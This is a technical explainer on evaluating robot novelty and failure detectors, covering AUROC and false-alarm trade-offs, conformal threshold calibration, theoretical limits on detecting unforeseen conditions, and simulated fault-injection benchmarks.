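# Testing robot novelty detectors on held-out perturbation families as a stand-in for unknown unknowns

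## What a robot novelty detector does and what its tests are meant to show

A robot novelty detector is a program that runs alongside a robot's main controller and raises an alarm when the robot's situation looks unlike normal operation. The controller is now often a policy, a program trained on examples to turn camera images and joint readings into movements. A policy's behaviour is hard to predict outside the range of those examples. Researchers also use the terms anomaly detection and out-of-distribution detection, with meanings that differ slightly between authors.

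When a robot is at work, nobody checks whether its outputs are correct. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) start from this problem in their survey, *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*. They describe the monitor as a trigger whose alarm can hand control to a simpler but safer system or to a human operator, or put the robot into a fail-safe mode.

Robot makers who rely on a novelty detector want to know how often it will work, especially on problems nobody foresaw. But a test can only include conditions that somebody has thought of. Testers usually work around this by withholding some kinds of abnormal condition while the detector is being developed, then scoring it on those. How well that score predicts performance on unforeseen conditions is an open question, and the answer depends partly on definitions.

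### From recordings to an alarm

When a household robot arm uses a learned policy to pour coffee, each attempt, from the start to success, failure or timeout, is called a rollout. To build a novelty detector for the arm, engineers first record its normal operation. They use one part of these recordings, called nominal data, to fit the detector and another to set its threshold. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) does this for a detector called FIDeL, using at most a few dozen human demonstrations split at random into equal halves. From the first half, FIDeL stores the average and usual spread of a set of visual features for each moment of the task and each patch of the camera image. During operation, it compares the current image with every stored moment and takes the closest match. The remaining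 mismatch is the anomaly score. FIDeL calculates the threshold from the second half of the demonstrations, which provides the range of scores to expect during normal operation.

Most detectors compute an anomaly score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for policies that learn by trial and error, defines a detector as a function that takes a recorded trajectory and returns one score per timestep, where a larger score means stronger evidence of an anomaly. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), the detector computes a score f(w) for the recent window w of observations and actions, and raises an alarm when f(w) > λ, where λ is a threshold calibrated on successful rollouts.

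In an ordinary rollout, the arm lifts the pot, pours and sets it down. The score varies and may rise a little while the gripper hides the cup, but it stays below λ, so the arm continues. In an abnormal rollout, the cup tips over and coffee spreads across a patch of table that was dry in every demonstration. The score rises above λ, and the arm stops and calls for a person.

Detectors differ in how many past steps they include in the score. One odd frame may be a passing reflection, so many detectors add up scores from several steps before comparing the total with a threshold. The baselines in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sum from the start of the rollout. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared that running total with a sliding window over recent steps. They found that the running total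 was slow and caught failures largely because failed rollouts last longer and so accumulate a higher sum. Scoring single steps instead raised false alarms on most successful rollouts.

Many teams set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the scores of successful rollouts to choose a threshold at which no more than a set share of new successful rollouts, say 5%, will raise an alarm. Römer and colleagues state that this guarantee covers only false alarms. It also assumes that the new rollouts come from the same conditions as the old ones.

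### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUROC

Suppose the arm has made 1,000 rollouts, 50 of which ought to have raised an alarm. The figures are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should raise an alarm | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Normal | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is 95 out of 950, or 10%. Many papers instead give the true negative rate, which is 90% here. Of the 135 alarms, 95 were false, even though the detection and false alarm rates look respectable, because normal rollouts are much more common. Some papers therefore add precision, the share of alarms that were justified. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), the detector on a robot reaching for a door handle had a detection rate of 82.3% and a precision of 73.8%. Its misses included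 a collision between the gripper and the handle.

All these figures are for a single threshold. Lowering it raises both detections and false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate over all thresholds and report the area under the curve (AUROC). The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) lists AUROC among the standard measures for robot failure detectors. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) gives an equivalent definition: if every faulty case is paired with every healthy case, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the faulty case scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

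A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose 95 of 100 normal rollouts score below every abnormal rollout, and the other five, recorded in low evening sun, score above every abnormal one. The AUROC is 0.95. If the robot's owner accepts only one false stop in 100 normal rollouts, the threshold must be above four of the five sunlit rollouts. That puts it above all the abnormal ones too, so the detection rate is zero. If the owner accepts five false stops in 100, the detection rate rises to 100%.

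Real detectors show a milder version of this. With the same pair of scores, Römer and colleagues caught 59% of failed rollouts at a false alarm rate of 13% under one type of threshold, and 91% at 35% under another. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports worse results for surveillance video. At the threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, or about three frames in every four, even for detectors calibrated and tested on the same dataset. The paper presents such volumes as what an AUC between 0.7 and 0.9 means in practice. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund had already objected to judging detectors with so little regard for the threshold in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023).

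### Novelty and failure

Filling in the first row of the table, "should raise an alarm", requires deciding whether the detector should flag novelty or failure, which don't always occur together. The recordings of Rolland and colleagues include a person walking past in the background and stray screws on the work surface, both new but harmless. A policy can also fail in a familiar scene, commonly because an object slips, something blocks the view, or small control errors add up (*EqC*, 2026). Other new conditions do cause failure. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), unfamiliar starting positions led a towel-folding robot to botch its first fold.

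A novelty detector scores how unfamiliar its input is. A failure detector predicts or reports that a rollout is failing, whether or not anything about it is new. Researchers often test one as if it were the other, and the result then depends on how the anomalies are labelled. On a soldering task, FIDeL's anomaly score had an AUROC of 86.7% when every anomaly counted as a positive. When Rolland and colleagues relabelled the harmless anomalies as normal, the true negative rate fell by 23 points. They recovered much of the loss by having a vision-language model inspect each alarm and discard the harmless ones, which brought the system to a detection rate of 85.8% and a true negative rate of 74.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which is built around the relations between objects, has since outscored FIDeL by a wide margin on BotFails, the set of household and industrial recordings published with FIDeL.

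*EqC* labels rollouts by outcome alone, so an alarm during a strange but successful rollout counts as an error. This suits an owner who dislikes needless stops. It also makes the detector's score depend on the policy, because a more capable policy will succeed despite some novelties that used to cause failures, and the same alarms will then count as false.

In practice, novelty is only a rough guide to failure. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) tested two policies on real robots, varying one factor at a time and comparing the share of starting images flagged as anomalous with the policy's success rate. The rank correlation was 0.6 for one policy and 0.8 for the other, and success rates predicted from the anomaly rates were off by about 20 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to rank dangers roughly, but not to support a safety claim. *RoboMD* (2024) is more pessimistic, stating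 that novelty detectors pick up strange textures and extreme lighting but miss subtle changes that make a policy fail.

### Novelty that nobody can observe, and novelty that does not matter

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, put these distinctions into formal terms. They separate the state of the world from the observation that the sensors deliver, and they keep a record E of the world states met so far. A new state v is a world novelty if it differs enough from everything on record:

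min over w in E of D(w, v) > δ

Here D measures dissimilarity for the task at hand and δ is a threshold. An observation novelty meets the same kind of condition, but with dissimilarity measured through the sensors. An agent novelty is an observation that the agent's program cannot match to any familiar state, which is roughly when a detector would raise its alarm. Harm is measured as regret, the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best available action. Regret also has a world version and an observation version.

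Their example is cart-pole, a standard simulation exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole from falling. The program receives four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and turning speed of the pole. It does not receive the strength of gravity, the masses, the length of the pole or the force of each push.

If the force of the push changes, the cart moves differently from what the program predicts, so the change shows up in the observations. Yet in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, the conference version of the work, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues found that a near-optimal controller with outdated assumptions balanced the pole as well as before over a wide range of forces. They call a novelty with almost no effect on regret a managed novelty. A steady sideways force on the cart, however, did hurt performance.

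The world could also contain a second cart and pole that the program does not observe and that never affects the first. Any change to this second cart and pole is an imperceptible novelty. It changes the world without affecting the four numbers, so no detector that works from those numbers can respond to it. This example is harmless, but a hairline crack in the coffee pot's handle would be just as imperceptible to the household arm and could cause harm.

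The framework's last category that matters for testing is nuisance novelty, where world regret and observation regret disagree significantly. If the task's score depended on noticing changes to the hidden second cart, the program's world regret would rise because of something that no action based on its observations could have fixed. An unseen pendulum that sometimes hits the pole could also make the two regrets differ. *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022), a later study by the same group, adds the example of the cart's colour, which a program that reads only positions and speeds can never report as changed. The framework's advice is to avoid such cases in evaluations or at least to account for them in the metrics. Leaving them out makes an evaluation less realistic, because they will occur in real use.

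### Perturbations and held-out families

Abnormal conditions rarely occur on their own, so testers create them with perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the robot, its sensors, its surroundings or its instructions. Perturbations that work in the same way form a family, such as sensor noise or added payload. Severity is the strength of a perturbation within its family, for instance 100 grams or two kilograms of extra coffee. Römer and colleagues changed the size of the blocks one robot had to sort and the initial shape of a rope another had to fold into a pretzel.

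A held-out family is one that the developers use only to score the detector, and not to fit it, tune it, set its threshold or select it. The door-handle team chose its threshold on 692 labelled frames, a fifth of them anomalous, so no family in those frames can count as held out. Römer and colleagues fitted and calibrated their detector on successful rollouts alone, but kept the window length and threshold type that scored best across their five test environments. The perturbations in those environments therefore slightly influenced the detector that the paper reports.

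Even when a team keeps a family completely out of the detector's development, the team still chose it, built it and knows exactly what it does. The family is therefore not an unknown unknown, which is a condition that no one involved in building or testing the robot had thought of. For the coffee arm, dim light may be a known condition, with recordings and test results. Pouring in a moving caravan may be foreseen but untested, if someone raised it at a meeting and nobody tried it. The team can't give an example of an unknown unknown, because writing one down means they have thought of it.

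Published definitions tend to blur this distinction. Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, follow ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard that separates known from unknown risks. They treat whatever the development data cover as known and whatever is absent or poorly represented as unknown. They knew of no public dataset with labelled anomalies of the type they needed, so they produced the "unknown" cases themselves with an error model. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, attribute out-of-distribution failures to conditions that were absent at design time from both the training data and the simulated test scenarios. Taken literally, this means a held-out family no longer counts as out-of-distribution once it joins the test suite.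 Boult and colleagues go further and contend that any set of changes that can be listed forms a closed world, so no procedure for generating novelties can be complete.

### The rate that makers want and the rate that tests report

Let each kind of abnormal condition k have a share p(k) in the deployment mix, the unknown proportions in which abnormal conditions occur in real use, and let d(k) be the detection rate for that kind at the threshold in use. Then

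wanted rate = Σ p(k) × d(k), summed over all kinds of abnormal condition

reported rate = (1/m) × Σ d(j), summed over the m kinds that researchers chose to test

The shares p(k) add up to 1. The reported rate gives every tested kind the same weight, 1/m, and every other kind no weight. The value of d(k) also depends on how severe the changes are, which testers choose too.

The weights matter because a detector generally does better on some types of anomaly than on others. Foorthuis (2020), in *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies*, a review of the wider literature, concludes that single detectors generally cannot find all types of anomaly, and that studies usually offer little insight into which types they miss. Sinha and colleagues describe the same problem for policies. If engineers train a home robot for the best average over ten chores, they may accept worse sweeping in exchange for better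 dishwashing, and the robot will then serve a household that mostly wants its floors swept poorly despite its good average.

The 2022 cart-pole study shows how much the overall detection rate can depend on the mix of novelty types. It used a three-dimensional version of the task, with balls bouncing around the cart, and a separate team devised four types of novelty without telling the detector's builders what they were. The detector caught 100% of changes to the balls themselves and 100% of changes in how they moved, but only 3% of changed relations and 1% of changed interactions. There were no false alarms. The equal-weight average is 51%, which is far from the rate for any single type. If the first two types made up 90% of novelties in deployment and the last two made up 10%, with each pair split equally, the detection rate would be about 90%. With the proportions reversed, it would be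 about 12%.

The types of change that the detector missed also did not affect the controller's balancing, and Boult, Windesheim and colleagues class them as nuisance novelties. The average detection rate for the other two types is 100%. Neither figure accounts for a fifth type of change that the evaluation team did not think of. That type has its own share and detection rate in the wanted rate, so without outside evidence about how large the share is, the reported rate puts no useful limit on the wanted rate.

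## What theory can and cannot guarantee about unforeseen conditions

No useful mathematical guarantee of detection can cover every possible novelty. To avoid false alarms during normal operation, a detector must let some inputs pass, and if a new condition produces only inputs of that kind, the detector will always miss it. Delayed camera images are a real example, because each one is an ordinary image that arrives late.

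Any guarantee needs assumptions. Sinha and colleagues consider provable safety for autonomous robots virtually unattainable without them, because designers generally cannot identify everything in the surroundings that affects a learned component.

### A ceiling on detection, but no floor

Let P be the distribution of a detector's inputs in normal operation, Q their distribution under some abnormal condition, and A the set of inputs that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is P(A), the probability that a normal input falls in A, and the detection rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of inputs:

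TV(P, Q) = max over sets B of |Q(B) − P(B)| = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|, summed over all inputs x

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Since A is one of the sets B,

detection rate − false alarm rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

Suppose the coffee arm's detector receives two readings at a time, the weight of the pot and the current in the arm's motor. The figures in this example are invented.

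| Weight and current | Normal | Worn motor | Miswired sensor | Blocked spout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, high | 45% | 40% | 5% | 90% |
| Heavy, low | 5% | 10% | 45% | 10% |
| Light, high | 5% | 5% | 45% | 0% |
| Light, low | 45% | 45% | 5% | 0% |
| Distance from normal | | 5% | 80% | 50% |

The worn motor barely changes the readings. At a false alarm rate of 10%, no detector that works from these pairs can catch more than 15% of the abnormal ones.

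The miswired sensor reports high current as low and low current as high. An alarm that flags pairs in which weight and current disagree goes off for 10% of normal pairs and 90% of miswired ones, and this difference of 80 points is the ceiling. An alarm that flags high current goes off for 50% of pairs in both conditions, because it ignores weight and the current alone has the same distribution with or without the fault. A large distance means that some detector could catch the fault, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot's detector will.

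Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, for any detector whose score discards information about the input, there are abnormal distributions for which the detection rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold. This holds even when the detector's makers know the normal distribution exactly.

The blocked spout is such a case for a detector that scores each pair by how rare it is in normal operation. The pot never empties, so every light reading becomes a heavy one. But the two common pairs share one score, the two rare pairs share another, and the rare pairs still make up 10% of the total, so the distribution of scores stays the same. The high-current alarm was useless for the miswired sensor but does better here, going off for 90% of pairs compared with 50% in normal operation. Engineers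 could also give the detector a longer record, in which the pot's constant weight would be unusual, but they would then have to reduce that record to a score, and the theorem would apply to the new score.

### What 20 calibration runs guarantee

Conformal prediction, the method that many teams use to set thresholds, does provide a guarantee without any knowledge of abnormal conditions. Suppose engineers set aside 20 successful rollouts, note the highest anomaly score in each, and accept a false alarm rate of at most a = 10%. They sort the n = 20 scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th as the threshold, where

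k = (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up = 21 × 0.9, rounded up = 19

The threshold is therefore the second-highest score. The guarantee requires a new normal rollout to be exchangeable with the 20 calibration rollouts, meaning that every ordering of the 21 is equally likely. The new score then has at most a 2 in 21 (9.5%) chance of exceeding the threshold. If the engineers had left two of the calibration scores (10%) above the threshold, the chance would have been 3 in 21 (14%).

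For a limit of 5%, the rule selects the highest of the 20 scores. For a limit of 1%, it requires a 21st score, which doesn't exist, so the detector can never raise an alarm. The engineers would need at least 99 rollouts to use the 1% limit.

These rates are averages over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. If the rollouts are independent and the threshold is the highest of 20 scores, there is a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) that the actual false alarm rate is above 10%. Exchangeability can also fail, for instance if the engineers calibrate in the morning and the arm works in the evening.

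The guarantee covers only false alarms because this calculation involves no abnormal rollouts. A detector that returned random numbers would satisfy the same guarantee, raising alarms on about 9.5% of rollouts whether they were normal or abnormal.

### What normal data alone can support

Many detectors estimate the probability density of normal data and flag inputs where it is low. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that even a perfect estimate does not guarantee that such a detector is reliable. Density is probability per unit of measurement, so it depends on the scale used to measure the inputs.

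Suppose the arm's normal grip force has a density of 0.2 per newton between 1 and 2 newtons, and 0.1 per newton between 2 and 10. A grip of 1.5 newtons has twice the density of a grip of 8 newtons. If the software records the natural logarithm of the force instead, the formula for changing variables multiplies each density by the force, giving 0.3 and 0.8. The stronger grip now looks more normal, although the recordings contain the same information. Le Lan and Dinh proved that, with two or more dimensions, a reversible change of representation can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

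One remedy is to divide the density of normal data by a density for anomalies. The ratio does not depend on the scale, but the detector's makers have to guess how anomalies are distributed.

Researchers disagree about how far this explains the failures of real density models. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles, can assign higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues blame estimation error, arguing that a house number would never turn up among the CIFAR-10 images, so a correct model would give it a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two sets are cleanly separate, because even slight Gaussian noise makes every image possible. If Zhang and colleagues are right, density models would detect novelties if their estimates were perfect and the novelties never overlapped with normal data, but nobody can check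 for overlap with a novelty that is unforeseen.

Overlap also matters in learning theory. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied algorithms that receive only normal examples. They call detection learnable for a collection of paired normal and abnormal distributions if, as examples accumulate, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error at a rate that holds for every pair.

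If the collection includes every possible pair, detection is not learnable with any nontrivial class of detectors. The obstacle is inputs that both normal and abnormal conditions can produce. The best response to such an input depends on how common abnormal conditions are, which normal recordings cannot show. AUROC does not depend on how common abnormal conditions are, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves impossibility results for AUROC too.

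In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that detection can remain unlearnable even when normal and abnormal inputs do not overlap, if the detector's complexity is unrestricted. Infinitely many boundaries between normal and abnormal fit any finite set of recordings. If a share s of inputs is abnormal, no learning rule can keep its expected error below s(1 − s) in every case. For s = 10%, that bound is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error of a detector that never raises an alarm.

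Detection becomes learnable if every abnormal input lies more than a known distance τ from every normal one. The detector then raises an alarm whenever an input is farther than τ from all stored recordings of normal inputs. It cannot miss an abnormal input, and false alarms become rarer as recordings fill in the normal range. If engineers also know an upper limit on the size of that range, they can calculate in advance how many recordings they need.

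This result depends on the known gap. Fang and colleagues give images with clearly different subjects and styles as a practical example. For a robot, the gap has to exist in the measurements that the detector compares, so a hairline crack that the camera cannot pick up creates no gap.

Learned features can lose differences between normal and abnormal inputs that exist in the raw data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that only a few feature dimensions separate the two, and that a network trained on normal data alone typically cannot identify those dimensions. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a similar problem on a different set of tests, where detectors without access to abnormal data performed worse than an oracle that had it. But some of the apparent failure came from a faulty benchmark, which counted a class used in training as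 abnormal. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

### Novelties already present in deployment recordings

A detection guarantee is possible if the robot's unlabelled recordings already contain the novelties. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) assumes a clean set of normal data, an unlabelled set that also contains anomalies, and a known upper limit on their share.

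Let f be the false alarm rate on clean data, m the share of deployment rollouts that raise an alarm, s the share that are abnormal, and d the detection rate. Every alarm comes from either a normal or an abnormal rollout, so

m = (1 − s) × f + s × d, which gives d = f + (m − f) / s

Suppose f is 2% and m is 6%. If 5% of the rollouts are abnormal, the detection rate is 82%. If the engineers know only that the abnormal share is at most 10%, the detection rate is at least 42%. This calculation doesn't require anyone to label the anomalies or even recognise them. It also weights each kind of anomaly by how often it occurred in use, which a test on chosen perturbations cannot do. Liu and colleagues use this relation to choose a threshold that reaches a target detection rate with high probability, after allowing for sampling error.

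That allowance can be large, because dividing by s magnifies errors. At s = 5%, an error of one percentage point in m changes d by 20 points. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) extended the analysis to comparisons between two detectors, using labelled anomalies. The required sample size includes the factor ((2 − s)/s)², which is 1,521 at s = 5% and 39,601 at s = 1%.

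The guarantee holds only if s stays within its limit and normal rollouts in deployment resemble the clean ones. If evening light had raised the false alarm rate in deployment from 2% to 4%, the true detection rate at s = 5% would be 44%, not 82%. The guarantee also applies only to the mix of novelties that produced the recordings, so it does not cover a new kind of condition that first occurs a month later.

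### Detecting harm instead of novelty

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, monitored how well a robot did its task instead of how unusual its inputs looked. They trained a policy together with an upper bound on its average cost in the training conditions, where the cost of each run lies between 0 and 1. After n runs in new conditions, one version of their detector raises an alarm if

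average cost > bound + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The square root is a margin for bad luck, and δ limits the probability that luck alone will exceed it.

For a robot arm trained to grasp 500 simulated mugs, the bound on the failure rate was 0.1, with at most a 1% chance of being wrong. Subtracting that 1% from an overall false alarm limit of 5% leaves δ = 0.04. After ten attempts the margin is 0.40, so six failures trigger an alarm. Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls and detected the change after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm.

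They also detected fan-generated wind of up to about 5 metres per second, which disturbed a drone but did not appear in the depth images its policy received. In a simulated test, rearranging the obstacles hardly affected the drone's performance, yet two standard novelty detectors flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the task-based method flagged 0.1%.

This approach gives a minimum detection rate even for unforeseen conditions, because the calculation depends on how often the robot fails and not on why. If a new condition makes the arm fail 90% of the time, the chance of at least six failures in ten attempts is 99.8%. If the condition raises the failure rate to 30%, three times the bound, the chance is 5%.

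The result holds only if the robot can measure its own performance and the runs are independent samples from the same new conditions. The robot also has to fail several times before the alarm goes off, which may be acceptable for dropped mugs but not for collisions with people.

Farid and colleagues also put an upper bound on the false negative rate, but they count a false negative only when the detector classifies harmful conditions as no worse than training. The detector can also return "unknown", so the bound does not guarantee a detection rate. On real obstacle courses with narrower gaps, ten flights did not provide enough evidence to trigger an alarm.

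### What experiments have to supply

Engineers can set a novelty detector's threshold from normal data and a false alarm limit, but the detection rate also depends on how abnormal conditions change the detector's scores. So makers who want an alarm before the robot fails, and who have no deployment recordings, have to measure the detection rate by experiment.

Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve and the threshold allows 5% false alarms. If an abnormal condition raises the average score by three standard deviations without changing the spread, the detection rate is 91%. If it raises the average by one standard deviation, the same detector at the same threshold has a detection rate of 26%.

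Adding known anomalies to the training data does not remove this dependence. Ye and colleagues found that doing so improved detection of some kinds of anomaly and worsened detection of others. Every measured detection rate therefore depends on the abnormal conditions the testers sampled, their severity and their proportions.

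## Faults and changes injected in simulation

Simulation is the cheapest way to measure how a detector responds to different faults. Engineers can start a fault at a chosen moment, set its strength and repeat the run as often as they like. They can also run an attempt with and without the fault, keeping the starting position and random events the same. Crashes damage no hardware, so the tests can be very large. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, generated 1,000 faulty runs for each of eight faults in seven simulated environments, or 56,000 runs.

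Someone has to program every simulated fault, so none of them is an unknown unknown. But these tests can measure how much a detector's performance varies between kinds of fault, and the variation is large.

### Editing a recording or running a fault live

To test the coffee arm's detector on a noisy weight sensor, engineers can add random errors to the weight readings in a recording of a successful pour. The pour still succeeds in the recording because the policy acted on the true weights. Engineers can instead add the errors while the policy is running. The policy then reacts to the wrong weights, perhaps by tilting the pot too far, and the recording contains both the noise and its consequences.

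Editing a fault into a finished recording allows a clean comparison, since the edited and original recordings differ only in the fault. It doesn't work for faults in the robot's motors or in the physics of its surroundings. If engineers changed the motor commands in a recording, for example, the new commands would not match the recorded movements. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues therefore edit recordings for sensor faults but inject motor and physics faults while the simulation runs.

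Even for sensor faults, an edited recording leaves out how the robot's behaviour changes in response to the bad readings. Danesh and Fern injected all their faults while the simulation was running, including four that affected only the sensors. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the sensor faults cut the policy's average reward from 3,297 to about 2,190, although they corrupted at most a fifth of the readings. A detector could therefore respond to the robot's changed behaviour as well as to the bad readings.

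### From altered gravity to correlated noise

Early benchmarks changed the physics of simple control tasks. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for cart-pole, a swinging pendulum and the video game Pong. In cart-pole, they multiplied or divided gravity, the two masses, the pole length and the pushing force by factors of up to ten, which gave 90 altered versions. In Pong, they corrupted the screen image. They scored detectors only on the versions in which the policy failed.

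Their main results give the best of several trials, which can be far from typical. With gravity at eight times its normal strength, one detector's AUROC ranged from 0.693 to 0.992 over five trials, with an average of 0.824.

Danesh and Fern, by contrast, left out faults that quickly made the policy crash or fall, because such failures are trivial to detect and leave no time for a warning. Their faults were also much milder. For example, gravity in cart-pole is normally 9.8, and they used values between 9 and 11, whereas Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro used values from 0.98 to 98.

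Danesh and Fern's four sensor faults were random noise, slow drift, wrong calibration and a sensor stuck at zero. Their four dynamics faults changed how the robot moves: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered parts such as heavier limbs or weaker engines. Averaged over four detectors, the AUROC ranged across environments from 92% to 96% for sensor faults and from 77% to 83% for dynamics faults.

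The faults that were harder to detect also tended to hurt performance more. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the policy's average reward was 2,678 in normal conditions. It fell to between 1,777 and 1,951 with sensor faults and to between 1,474 and 1,597 with dynamics faults.

The detectors raised false alarms on roughly 7% to 20% of normal time steps. At 10%, a robot that runs its detector ten times a second would average one false alarm per second. Danesh and Fern consider these rates too high for practical use and call for an improvement of several orders of magnitude.

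Changing a single setting could make one fault easier to detect and another harder. These detectors predict future sensor readings and use the prediction error as the anomaly score. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead instead of one made slow drift much easier to detect, because the drift had time to build up, but it made a sensor stuck at zero harder to detect.

The noise in these early benchmarks usually consisted of a fresh random error at every step. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that many real faults persist. A smudge on a camera lens, for instance, causes a whole series of similar errors. To imitate this, they made each error depend on the one before:

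error now = φ × previous error + new random error

With φ = 0.95, most of each error carries over to the next step. In a second version, each error depends on the error two steps earlier.

Nasvytis and colleagues trained their policies with independent noise. At a random moment in each test run, they switched to correlated noise of the same magnitude, so a detector had to respond to the pattern of the noise to score well.

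PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), one of the strongest detectors at the time, predicts the next state from the current state and action and uses the prediction error as its score. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on severe versions of five standard faults in cart-pole. On correlated noise, it averaged 0.51, 0.59 and 0.57 in three groups of tests, hardly better than guessing. The main exception was a simulated arm with errors correlated from one step to the next, where PEDM averaged 0.84. Nasvytis and colleagues had predicted the poor results, reasoning that correlated errors may have little effect on how one state follows from another.

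They designed DEXTER to fill the gap. It calculates statistics over the last ten steps, such as the number of peaks and how closely readings resemble earlier ones. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 correlated-noise tests, but on the severe cart-pole faults that PEDM caught easily, its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.71.

Detectors for image classifiers specialise in the same way. BROAD, a 2023 benchmark, tests them on several kinds of unusual image. When the classifier was a vision transformer, the ViM detector scored 95.8 on images from classes the classifier had not learned, but 56.9 on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the classifier.

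### Nine faults in a simulated lander

OOD-RL-Bench, released in July 2026, compares more types of detector on one task, LunarLander, in which a policy has to land a small spacecraft. At each step the policy receives eight readings, including position, speed and tilt, and either fires one of three engines or does nothing. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights and tested them on 20 flights for each of nine faults. Flights lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault always began at step 166.

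The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The false alarm column gives the share of normal steps that the detector would flag if its threshold were set to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay is the average number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm at the detector's preset threshold. A flight without an alarm counts as 334 steps, the time left after the fault begins.

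| Fault | Method | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in readings | Edited | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings dropping to zero | Edited | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Edited | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Edited | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
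| Delayed readings | Edited | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine | Live | Density estimate | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| Exaggerated movements | Live | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | Live | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |
| Movements exaggerated more and more | Live | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |

The four faults that were easiest to detect were all edited into finished recordings. Each fault was injected by only one method, so the results don't show how much easier editing made them to detect.

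Delayed readings were hard to detect, even though they too were added by editing the recordings. Each reading was up to ten steps old but, like a delayed camera image, ordinary in itself. In an invented example, the lander is at a height of 50 metres and falling at 4 metres per second at step 200. The main engine fires, and by step 210 the lander is at 47 metres and falling at 2 metres per second. With a ten-step delay, the recording for step 210 shows 50 metres and 4 metres per second, which is as ordinary as the true state.

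The only clue is that the recorded speed doesn't change until ten steps after the engine fires. PEDM uses actions as well as states, which helps to explain why it did best, though its AUROC was only 0.697.

The recordings contain the action that the policy ordered, not the one that the engine carried out, so the stuck engine fault itself is not in the data. The detector still scored well on this fault because the stuck engine soon pushed the lander into positions and speeds that are rare in normal flight, and a density estimate is well suited to detecting rare states. Mittag and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that the detector can identify engine faults. A stuck engine that barely altered the flight would be much harder to detect this way.

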